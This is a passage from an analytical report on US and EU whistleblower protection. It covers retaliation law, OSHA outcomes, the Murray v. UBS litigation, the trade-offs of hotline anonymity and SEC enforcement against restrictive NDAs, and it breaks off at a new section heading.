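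Someone who mentions a problem to a manager may not think of this as whistleblowing until the manager reacts badly. By then the manager knows who complained, so protection has to cover that first conversation to help them.

### Protection that starts at the SEC

Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate investment company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that a supervisor had removed internal controls. The company fired him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act and lost. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether the Act protected employees who had not reported to the SEC. One circuit had required a report to the SEC and two had not, according to *In Digital Realty the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018), a note by the law firm Covington.

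In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, 2018). He had reported only to his employer, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could not drop the Dodd-Frank Act's "tell the SEC" condition (quoted by Courthouse News).

Somers could have used an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud internally or externally. But it requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* notes that he never made one. Sarbanes-Oxley also provides only ordinary back pay, while Dodd-Frank doubles it, and requires workers to start with an agency instead of a court.

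The ruling follows the wording of the Act, but the result is odd. Eighteen of the 22 insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had first tried to fix the problem inside the company, as had most callers to the British advice line. Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who do this from retaliation until they contact the SEC. A careful lawyer would now advise an employee to write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, which is the opposite of what most companies want. Someone at an unlisted company who speaks only to a manager may not be protected by either law.

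### How OSHA decides retaliation complaints

OSHA investigates complaints of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley and more than 20 other laws. Its figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023 give the outcome for each person who complained.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | All laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 9 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 (58%) | 10,808 (57%) |
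| Worker withdrew it | 83 (10%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Worker took it to federal court | 89 (11%) | 325 (2%) |
| Total | 803 | 19,003 |

When OSHA itself decided a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, it ruled for the worker about one time in 50. Counting settlements, about one worker in five got something. That share has hardly changed in a long time. A review by GAO, Congress's auditor, found favourable outcomes in 21% of complaints in fiscal 2007, nearly all of them settlements.

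A low success rate doesn't prove that OSHA gets most decisions wrong. Some workers who complain are poor performers, and others complain about things the law does not cover. Employers facing strong complaints have reason to settle, which leaves OSHA with weaker ones to decide. Workers with good lawyers may prefer a jury. But nobody has an independent count of how many of the 466 dismissed workers had suffered retaliation, and there is some reason to doubt the investigations. In *Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (DOL OIG, 2010), the Labor Department's own inspector general found that some complaints were not properly investigated.

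Settlements were "generally minimal", according to the same audit. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles a worker who wins to reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal costs, but one who settles gets whatever the employer agrees to. The 19% who settled could include some who recovered most of their losses and many who accepted a few weeks' pay.

OSHA's tables don't give waiting times. Sarbanes-Oxley lets a worker move to federal court if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision after 180 days, so the 89 people who did so had normally waited about six months. A worker who stays in the Labor Department's process can also face several stages. The Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025), written for a similar law on money laundering, sets out an OSHA investigation, then a completely new hearing before an administrative judge, then a further review.

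Waits have probably grown. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note from Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. New cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352 over the same period, so the number per employee rose from about 22 to 29. The Department of Labor has proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new civil rights office, which would handle complaints under every law except the one on workplace safety.

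### Fourteen years of *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray's case shows how long a worker with a strong claim can wait. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to make his research support their business. According to the summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (Wiessner, 2025) reports that the bank attributed the firing to a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs.

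Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who claims to have been fired for reporting must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the worker anyway.

A jury found for Murray. According to the law firm Proskauer, the award was $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for other harm, with nothing for future earnings. The court added $1.77 million for Murray's legal costs, almost twice his own award. Claims Journal's *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (2022) reports that at the time of the trial he was working for an hourly wage at a grocery store.

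In 2022 the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict in Murray's favour because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a worker need not show that the employer felt hostility, only that it treated the worker worse because of the report. Under that standard, a manager who removes a whistleblower to keep the traders happy has retaliated even if the manager bears no grudge.

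The ruling matters beyond finance because Congress has used the same two-step test in several industries. Neal, Fink and Vest, writing for a firm that represents employers, thought the ruling changed little in practice (*No Retaliatory Intent Required?*, 2024). They were probably right for many employers, since two other appeals courts had already taken the Supreme Court's view.

UBS then objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In February 2025, two of the three Second Circuit judges found this too broad and threw out the verdict again, ruling that reporting must actually help to cause the dismissal (*Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC*, 2025). For example, if a company decides to dismiss someone for poor work and then asks its lawyers whether the person's complaints create a legal risk, the complaints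 have affected how the dismissal happened but did not help to cause it.

Murray's lawyers argued in the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other appeals courts used the broader definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, so the disagreement remains. On 19 February 2026, the trial judge ordered a full retrial. The two sides settled three weeks later, ending a dispute that had lasted 14 years (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

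Murray established a rule that should help other workers, but his own case ended in a settlement in place of a verdict. It is too early to tell whether the rule has changed outcomes at OSHA, because the agency's figures for each law stop before the 2024 decision. OSHA upheld nine of 803 complaints in years when the test was already meant to favour workers, so the test's wording is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

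### Three things a legal right can do

A law against retaliation can discourage an employer from firing a whistleblower, compensate the whistleblower if they are fired, or get them back to work while the dispute continues. Someone deciding whether to report would value each of these differently.

Compensation reduces *L*, the loss from retaliation, only by the amount the person expects to recover. If one complaint in five leads to a payment and the average payment is $100,000 (an invented and probably generous figure), the expected recovery is $20,000. That is about a fifth of the $97,000 loss in the earlier example, and the money may arrive years after the person needs it. A person with strong evidence could expect more, but few people know how strong their evidence is before they lose their job.

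Deterrence could be worth much more, because it reduces *q*, the chance of retaliation. Yet the employer faces the same $20,000. If silencing an employee protects a $2 million profit, even a 60% chance of paying $100,000 would be a small price. Legal fees and bad publicity raise the cost, and UBS went through a trial and repeated appeals. But a large bank can bear a long lawsuit better than a grocery store worker can, so expensive litigation may discourage the worker more than the employer.

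Employers can also retaliate in ways that are hard to prove. Some relators told Kesselheim and colleagues that their company changed their duties until they could not meet their sales targets, which gave it an excuse to dismiss them. Putting the burden of proof on the employer helps because the company must then justify the new duties as well as the missed targets.

Complaint records can't show whether deterrence works, because a manager who decides not to fire someone leaves no record. OSHA had about 250 Sarbanes-Oxley cases a year in 2005 and 2006, and received an average of 114 a year between 2018 and 2023. The number may have fallen because employers became more careful, but it may equally have fallen because workers gave up on OSHA or went to the SEC after Dodd-Frank offered them more. The better evidence is the earlier finding by Johnson, Schwab and Koval that statutory protection improved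 workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties.

Interim reinstatement can protect a worker during the delay. When OSHA upholds a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, it can order the employer to take the worker back immediately, even if the employer appeals. With such an order, Murray might have kept a salary throughout. But OSHA has to uphold the complaint first, so no more than nine of the 803 people in the table could have received one. A law that allowed reinstatement within weeks, on a lower standard of proof, would reach more people, but it would sometimes force a company to take back someone it had dismissed for good reason.

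Returning to the job may also be unbearable, or pointless if colleagues refuse to cooperate. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest temporary financial or medical benefits for relators while their cases continue. Kenny and Fotaki (2021) likewise found in *The costs and labour of whistleblowing* that whistleblowers' survival after a disclosure depended on support from institutions or, failing that, friends and family. A fund covering a year's pay, as suggested earlier, would not require anyone to prove why the employer acted.

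## Anonymity in hotline and agency records

Anonymity can prevent an employer from retaliating against a whistleblower, while compensation comes only after the retaliation. How well anonymity works depends on who learns the whistleblower's name and how much the report reveals about their identity.

### Four arrangements

If the insulin pump engineer reports confidentially, the recipient knows the engineer's name and promises to keep it secret. If the engineer sends an unsigned letter, the recipient doesn't know who wrote it and can't ask questions. Many web hotlines give anonymous reporters a case number and password so that they can return to answer investigators' questions. The engineer can also report through a lawyer, who knows the engineer's name and passes messages in both directions.

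The SEC accepts anonymous tips from people without a lawyer, but those people can't earn a reward. To be eligible, an anonymous whistleblower must have a lawyer and give that lawyer a signed form when submitting the tip. The lawyer checks the client's identity and keeps identifying details out of what the SEC receives, according to *What Does Anonymous SEC Whistleblowing Involve?*, a page from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

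| Arrangement | Who knows the name | Can investigators ask questions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The recipient | Yes | The recipient may leak the name or have to reveal it in court |
| Anonymous, one-way | Nobody | No | Investigators can't fill gaps in the report |
| Anonymous, two-way messaging | Nobody | Only if the reporter returns | Each visit can leave a trace |
| Anonymous through a lawyer | The lawyer, and the SEC before it pays a reward | Yes, through the lawyer | The reporter has to find a lawyer |

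### How a name can leak

All four arrangements hide the name, but the company may still learn what the report says. Suppose the engineer attaches the altered test results to a hotline report. The company can look up who opened, copied or printed that file, and rule out anyone who first saw it after the report arrived. Its network records may show that one of the remaining people visited the hotline's website from a work laptop 20 minutes before the report came in. The attached file may also contain the name of the account that saved it.

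Writing style can also help identify who wrote a report. A manager who has read the engineer's emails for years may recognise a favourite phrase or a habitual spelling mistake, and software can compare the report with old emails more systematically. A lawyer who retells the facts in their own words removes most of this evidence. Two-way messaging creates more evidence, because every answer to an investigator is another writing sample and another visit to the website.

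The facts in a report may be enough on their own to identify the person who made it. If the report describes a conversation between three people, a manager who took part has only two suspects.

### Five people and one document

Suppose five people, including the engineer, had access to the altered results, and the manager is sure one of them reported. With no other clues, the manager would put the probability that any one of them reported at 20%. If 1,000 people had had access, the probability would be 0.1%, so the same promise of anonymity protects the engineer much less in the group of five.

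Managers usually know more than this. Give each person a weight, *w*, for how likely they seem to have reported compared with the others. The probability that the manager assigns to person *i* is then

*P*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅).

If the engineer had complained about the test at a meeting, the manager might think the engineer six times as likely to have reported as any of the four others. The probability that the engineer made the report would then rise to 6/10, or 60%. If the manager also noticed a phrase three times as likely to appear in a report by the engineer as in one by a colleague, the engineer's weight would triple from 6 to 18, and the probability would rise to 18/22, or 82%.

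| What the manager knows | Engineer | Each of the four colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | 20% | 20% |
| Who complained earlier | 60% | 10% |
| Whose phrase it is | 82% | 4.5% |

A manager who dismisses the most likely suspect will now dismiss the engineer, even if a colleague wrote the report. Anonymity then does not protect the engineer, and it protects the colleagues only because the manager suspects the engineer instead. Many whistleblowers are probably in the engineer's position, since most of those in the interviews and advice-line records had first complained to a manager.

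If the manager has no clues beyond the access list and dismisses one of the five at random, the reporter's expected loss falls from $97,000 (the figure from the earlier example) to $19,400, but each of the four colleagues now faces the same expected loss. Anonymity then spreads the harm over five people without reducing the total, and it protects no one if the manager punishes all five.

Investigators can make the group larger by asking the company for many files instead of only the one mentioned in the tip. This works for the same reason that inspecting companies without a tip does.

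### Anonymous reports to company hotlines

The largest set of hotline figures comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations, each of which received at least ten. In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another vendor, gives 56%.

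The median gives an organisation with 50 reports the same weight as one with 50,000. NAVEX also gives the anonymous share for each of 24 kinds of complaint, and weighting these by how common each kind is suggests that only about 28% of all reports were anonymous. The organisations with the most reports are probably those that also record conversations with managers and HR staff, where people nearly always give their names.

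These figures mostly cover everyday conflicts at work. Product quality and safety made up only 0.7% of reports. The median organisation received 1.65 reports a year per 100 employees. At that rate, a company with 2,000 staff and a typical mix of reports would receive 33 a year, and one about product quality or safety roughly every four years.

Investigators at the median organisation upheld 50% of named reports, at least in part, and 34% of anonymous ones. This is the best evidence that anonymity makes a report harder to investigate, but the two groups of reports also differ in other ways, including in subject. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators upheld 74% of all data privacy reports. For discrimination, which is harder to prove, 40% of reports were anonymous and investigators upheld 32%. NAVEX's figures imply that these differences in subject would produce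 a gap of about five points, almost a third of the actual one, even if named and anonymous reports on the same subject were equally likely to be upheld.

The gap could also be wider than it looks. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which presumably happens more often when they can't ask the reporter for more.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
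| Web | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, generally in person | 3% | 60% |

Web reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports, yet investigators upheld more of them, so anonymity can't be the only thing that affects whether a report is upheld. People may write a more careful account at home than they give over the telephone, or the two routes may attract different complaints.

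Two-way messaging helps only if reporters return to the system. In the median organisation, 31% of anonymous reporters did so at least once, up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. Investigators with questions for the other 69% got no answer. The share of anonymous reports upheld stayed at 34% while the return rate rose, but returning may still help. If it made a report 20 percentage points more likely to be upheld, the five-point rise in the return rate would increase the overall share upheld by only one point.

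### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested some executives' view that a busy hotline is a sign of trouble. They used nearly two million NAVEX reports from about 1,000 listed companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. NAVEX gave them neither names nor the text of the reports.

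Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average company and one that used it more than five in six others did. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Audit Analytics reports that heavier users also had fewer government fines, and Stubben and Welch found no sign that their employees went to regulators more often.

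They argue that internal reports help managers deal with problems before anyone sues. If serious misconduct were the main cause of both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer. This is a good reason not to treat a large number of hotline reports as a bad sign.

This correlation doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. A well-run company may both encourage staff to speak up and treat its customers fairly, and so face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. A badly run company that doubled its reports by advertising its hotline, but ignored them, would probably face as many lawsuits as before.

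Vendors have an interest in the view that reporting reduces fines. NAVEX claims on a marketing page, *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, that more internal reporting "can lower fines by as much as $8 million". U4, an anti-corruption helpdesk, more carefully describes the volume of reports as inversely associated with fines and lawsuits.

The findings are more useful as a warning against treating an absence of reports as a good sign. Stubben and Welch, writing for NAVEX Global (2018), describe executive teams whose goal was to receive no reports. A company can achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline, or by making them uncomfortable using it.

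### Rewarded and famous whistleblowers

The SEC has published little about anonymity. The D&O Diary's *SEC’s Annual Report Highlights Whistleblower Awards* (2016) reports that almost a quarter of award recipients had submitted their tips anonymously through a lawyer. An earlier article from Washington University in St. Louis put the share at one-fifth. Both figures are based on small numbers of people. The SEC's *2016 Annual Report to Congress on the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program* (2016) covers only 34 recipients, so a quarter of them is about eight people.

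About half of the recipients already had a lawyer when they submitted their tips, so roughly half of those who could have stayed anonymous and still earned a reward chose to do so. The rest may have trusted the SEC's promise of confidentiality or already left the company.

These figures don't show whether anonymous tips succeed more or less often than named ones, because the SEC has not published the share of all tips that are anonymous. Anonymous tips would be nearly five times as common among successful tips as among all tips if that share were 5%, but half as common if it were 50%. The annual report for fiscal 2025 doesn't give the anonymous share of tips or of rewards. Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023) criticises the SEC for using whistleblowers' anonymity as a reason to withhold totals that could not identify anyone, and for publishing almost nothing that compares successful tips with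 unsuccessful ones.

Only 13% of the 30 famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, but this is very weak evidence about how often ordinary reporters do. Journalists can tell a better story about a named person, so named whistleblowers are more likely to become famous. If half of all whistleblowers were anonymous but named ones were seven times as likely to become famous, one famous case in eight, or 12.5%, would be anonymous. Beri and Baker also attribute the low figure to their choice of famous cases, and they recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.

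### Whether anonymity is worth its costs

SEC Whistleblower Advocate, a site run by lawyers who represent whistleblowers, calls anonymous reporting "the best protection against retaliation" and says senior people are more likely to choose it, which makes sense if they have the most to lose. This is one lawyer's experience, and neither the hotline figures nor the SEC's show whether anonymous reporters suffer less retaliation than named ones. The number of people who withhold their names when a hotline lets them is better evidence that anonymity matters to reporters.

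The main objection is that investigators can do less with an anonymous report. If anonymity explains the whole gap in NAVEX's figures, investigators would uphold 34 of a hundred anonymous reports, and 50 if the same reports had names. A company that insisted on names would uncover more wrongdoing only if more than 68 of those hundred people (34 divided by 0.50) still came forward. If differences in subject matter explain five points of the gap, the threshold rises to about 76. Cases closed for lack of information would lower it, perhaps by a lot. Nobody knows how many anonymous reporters would give their names if they had to, but it seems unlikely that three-quarters would.

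Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. A worker who sues has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the manager can reply that nobody knew who had made it. The engineer would have to give up anonymity to prove authorship. The signed form that the lawyer kept or a hotline case number would help prove it, but neither shows what the manager knew. A record of the manager searching the access logs for the reporter would be much stronger evidence. Anonymous complaints about retaliation are also hard to remedy, because a company can't reinstate someone it can't identify. In 2025, 31% of the retaliation reports in NAVEX's data were anonymous.

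In the earlier examples, a named reporter who loses $97,000 might expect to recover $20,000, for a net loss of $77,000. By this rough estimate, anonymity would be worth having even if an anonymous reporter could recover nothing, as long as it reduced the chance of retaliation by more than about a fifth. It should easily do that when hundreds of people had access to the document.

Anonymity might not help the engineer with four colleagues. Suppose the manager would certainly dismiss a named reporter, and that the chance of dismissing an anonymous suspect equals the manager's level of suspicion. At 60% suspicion, the engineer's expected loss is about $58,000, so anonymity helps. At 82%, it is about $79,000, slightly more than the loss from reporting by name. Someone the manager would suspect immediately may do better to report openly and keep proof of it, so that the manager can't later claim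 not to have known.

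## Nondisclosure agreements: enforcement cases and legal limits

An engineer who decides to report openly may have signed a contract that forbids it. Employees sign some of these contracts when they join, before they have anything to report, and others when they leave, in exchange for money.

### Clauses that discourage reporting

Suppose the insulin pump maker dismisses the engineer and offers six months' pay for signing a separation agreement. An NDA would stop the engineer from disclosing the altered test results, and a non-disparagement clause would stop the engineer from calling the pumps unsafe. A duty to notify would let the engineer go to a regulator only after telling the company or getting its permission, so the engineer could not report anonymously.

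An agreement may also waive rewards, which leaves the engineer free to report but unable to collect a reward for it. A forced arbitration clause sends retaliation disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court, usually out of public view. The agreement may also require the engineer to repay money or give up company shares for breaking any of its terms. OpenAI's exit agreements put departing staff's equity at risk in this way and were later the subject of a complaint to the SEC.

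In the earlier inequality, a waiver reduces the expected reward to zero. A duty to notify raises *q*, the extra chance of retaliation, and threatening the employee's pay or shares raises *C*, the other costs of reporting.

### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The SEC mainly uses Rule 21F-17 against such clauses. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone from hindering a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for certain confidences between lawyers and clients. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

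The SEC's ban on impeding whistleblowers applies whether or not the attempt works, so the SEC doesn't have to find anyone who kept quiet. Requiring that proof would make the ban nearly useless, since people silenced by a contract don't tell the SEC about it. An agency looking for them would mostly find people who had spoken up despite the contract.

The drawback is that a company can pay a penalty for a clause that changed nobody's behaviour. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls the rule "outrageously broad". The companies in the cases below all settled, so no court ruled on Bishop's criticism in those cases.

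### From KBR to Foot Locker

The first case concerned KBR, an engineering firm that made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement under which they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without approval from the company's lawyers. According to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), KBR paid $130,000 and added a sentence to the statement saying employees could go to federal agencies without permission. The law firm WilmerHale's note, *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement*, adds that the statement was much older than the rule and that the SEC knew of no attempt to enforce it.

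The investment firm D. E. Shaw used stronger terms. From 2011 to 2019, its new employees promised not to disclose anything learned at work that could reasonably be expected to damage the firm, with no exception for reports to the SEC. About 400 departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, or lose deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. The SEC (2023) fined the firm $10 million, which NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* describes as over 20 times the previous record for breaking the rule.

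A declaration like this is especially hard on someone who has already sent an anonymous tip, because they must lie, give up the money or reveal that they reported. The property company CBRE used a similar declaration but added that nothing in the agreement prevented employees from filing a charge with an agency. Goodwin's *Employers Are Strongly Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection Language in Agreements* (2023), a note from a law firm that advises employers, explains that the SEC found this exception insufficient because it covered only future reports, while the declaration was about past ones.

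J.P. Morgan Securities required clients who received more than $1,000 to settle a complaint to keep the facts confidential. They could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it themselves, so the SEC would have had to learn of the problem from someone else first. According to the SEC's order, at least 362 clients signed, for payments of up to about $165,000. The $18 million penalty, announced in the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), is the largest of the cases here.

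| Company | Clause | People who signed | Penalty | Penalty per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Permission needed to discuss an investigation | Not published | $130,000 | – |
| CBRE (2023) | Declaration of no complaints | More than 800 | $375,000 | Under $470 |
| Monolith Resources (2023) | Waiver of rewards | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| D. E. Shaw (2023) | NDA with no exception; declaration of no complaints | About 400 leavers | $10 million | About $25,000 |
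| J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | No voluntary contact with the SEC | At least 362 | $18 million | Up to $49,700 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | Waiver of rewards | About 148 | $148,000 | $1,000 |

The figure for D. E. Shaw is too high because its NDA also bound employees who had not left. Even so, the penalties clearly don't correspond to the number of people affected.

The SEC has brought fewer of these cases recently. Its whistleblower office wrote in its fiscal 2024 report that the SEC had "sent a strong message" about agreements that impede reporting, as quoted in Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). The SEC's fiscal 2025 report doesn't mention the rule. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first since January 2025 and the first under Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

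Foot Locker's separation agreements expressly allowed former staff to take part in SEC investigations, but made them give up any reward. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) acknowledges that the agency knew of nobody who had declined to report as a result, and that the company had begun removing the clause before investigators contacted it.

Bishop's criticism is strongest on waivers, because they don't stop anyone from communicating. The SEC's answer is that rewards are a critically important incentive to come forward, according to Jenner & Block's summary in *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. The earlier worked example supports the SEC's view. The expected reward was enough to justify reporting for the money alone, but someone who had signed a waiver would report only if conscience was worth more to them than the $97,000 loss.

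Foot Locker's penalty would do little to deter a company with something to hide. If waivers had a 15% chance of preventing a single $1 million sanction, they would save the company about $150,000 on average. That is slightly more than the fine, so the company would gain from using them even if the SEC was certain to discover them.

Companies can now also publicly deny the SEC's findings after they settle. In May 2026 the agency dropped a policy, over 50 years old, that had barred settling parties from doing so (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026). A company could therefore pay the penalty and still tell its staff that the clause had been lawful.

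### What the law already voids or excuses

The SEC can penalise companies under Rule 21F-17, but the rule doesn't directly protect an employee whose company sues them for revealing a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes people immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a court filing made under seal, such as a relator's complaint.

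The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in contracts that cover confidential information. An employer who leaves it out can still sue an employee over a trade secret, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act. This penalty is mild because it matters only if the employer sues and wins. The immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist or breaking into a computer system to get the evidence.

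Article 21 of the EU Directive goes further by protecting people who break secrecy to reveal a breach even if they do so publicly, provided the disclosure meets the Directive's conditions. It also protects them from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer who copied test results against company policy would probably be protected, but one who hacked into a manager's account would not. If the company sues for defamation or breach of secrecy, a whistleblower can rely on the report to seek dismissal.

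The Directive forbids using forced arbitration to limit a whistleblower's rights, and Sarbanes-Oxley voids it for retaliation claims under that law. But US appeals courts have held that employers can force Dodd-Frank retaliation claims into arbitration. A worker's arbitration agreement doesn't stop a federal agency from suing the employer, according to a list of cases from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

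One appeals court refused to enforce an employee's release of False Claims Act claims, while another upheld a release because the government already knew about the fraud. The distinction makes sense because a release does less harm when the government already has the information. Some AI bills would void waivers of whistleblower rights outright.

### Why a void clause can still deter

Few employees know these rules, and an unenforceable clause looks the same on paper as a binding one. If the engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that the company could take back $400,000 in deferred pay, the clause adds $100,000 to the expected cost of reporting, even if the true legal risk is zero. That is more than the $97,000 career loss in the earlier example. A lawyer could correct the mistake, and the trade-secret immunity at least makes it safe to ask one.

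Vague exceptions in NDAs don't help employees much. Dale (2024) reports a warning from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, about NDAs that forbid disclosure "to the extent permitted by law". This wording technically allows whistleblowing, but employees have to work out what the law permits and bear the consequences if they get it wrong. D. E. Shaw emailed its staff in 2017 to say that they could talk to regulators, but people who left in 2022 still had to sign a release that suggested otherwise. The release probably influenced them more than the earlier email did.

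Even employees who know their rights may not want to defend them in court. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) reports that more than 100 employers have sued the review website Glassdoor to find out who wrote about them. Most of these suits failed, but a reviewer could not have known the outcome in advance.

An experiment on noncompete clauses, which restrict working for competitors, also suggests that contract wording affects behaviour. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, randomly varied whether about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters included such a clause. Removing it made people more likely to move, even though the contracts were short-term and a lawsuit would seldom be worth the expense. But every contract also included an NDA, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of NDAs.

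### State limits on NDAs

Laws in three states offer a more direct test. From 2019, California barred employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on staff signing away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. Narrower laws took effect in New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. All three laws preserved trade secret protection.

Sockin and colleagues used more than 3.6 million Glassdoor reviews from 2015 to 2021 to see whether employees began to say more about their employers. They could not see who had signed an NDA, so they estimated how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries from a separate survey of 33,000 workers. The estimates ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

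The three states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so a simple comparison with other states could mislead. Sockin and colleagues therefore added a third comparison to the difference-in-differences method, between industries with many NDAs and industries with few. Suppose ratings in the three states fell by 0.12 stars where NDAs were common and by 0.02 where they were rare, while in other states they fell by 0.03 and not at all. The estimated effect is

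[(−0.12) − (−0.02)] − [(−0.03) − 0] = −0.07 stars.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all industries in a state equally, as well as nationwide trends in each industry.

The laws lowered the average rating by an estimated 5%, or 0.16 stars out of five. One-star reviews became 16% more common, and the section on a job's drawbacks grew 8% longer while the section on its advantages didn't change. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22% from a low base, or roughly four more reviews per thousand. Employees who wrote negative reviews also became about a fifth less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives slightly larger effects from the published version, with ratings down by about 6% and mentions of harassment up by 24%.

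The 5% figure assumes that the effect grows linearly with NDA use, starting from an industry with no NDAs, but the data include no such industry. The difference between construction and professional services, which the data cover, is only about 0.08 stars. The laws also strengthened protection from retaliation. If that protection mattered more in industries with many NDAs, it would account for some of the effect attributed to the limits on NDAs.

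Reviewing an employer is also much easier than reporting wrongdoing. A review takes a few minutes, needs no evidence and gives the writer access to other people's reviews, while a report to a regulator may lead to interviews and years of waiting. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%, but they had no industry figures for these charges, so they could not separate the effect of the NDA limits from those of the other new laws or the #MeToo movement. Workplace inspections prompted by complaints to OSHA rose by an estimated 43%, but the increase was not statistically significant and came when Covid-19 was giving workers new reasons to complain.

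Cheng, Li and Yang found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers increased significantly after states limited NDAs, especially in industries that used NDAs heavily. Recorded violations also rose. Even before these laws, an NDA could not lawfully stop a worker from complaining to OSHA, so if the laws caused the increase, some workers had probably kept quiet because of unenforceable clauses.

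Recorded violations may rise because inspectors find more of the existing problems, even if workplaces have not become more dangerous. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), finds that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs.

### The employer's case for confidentiality

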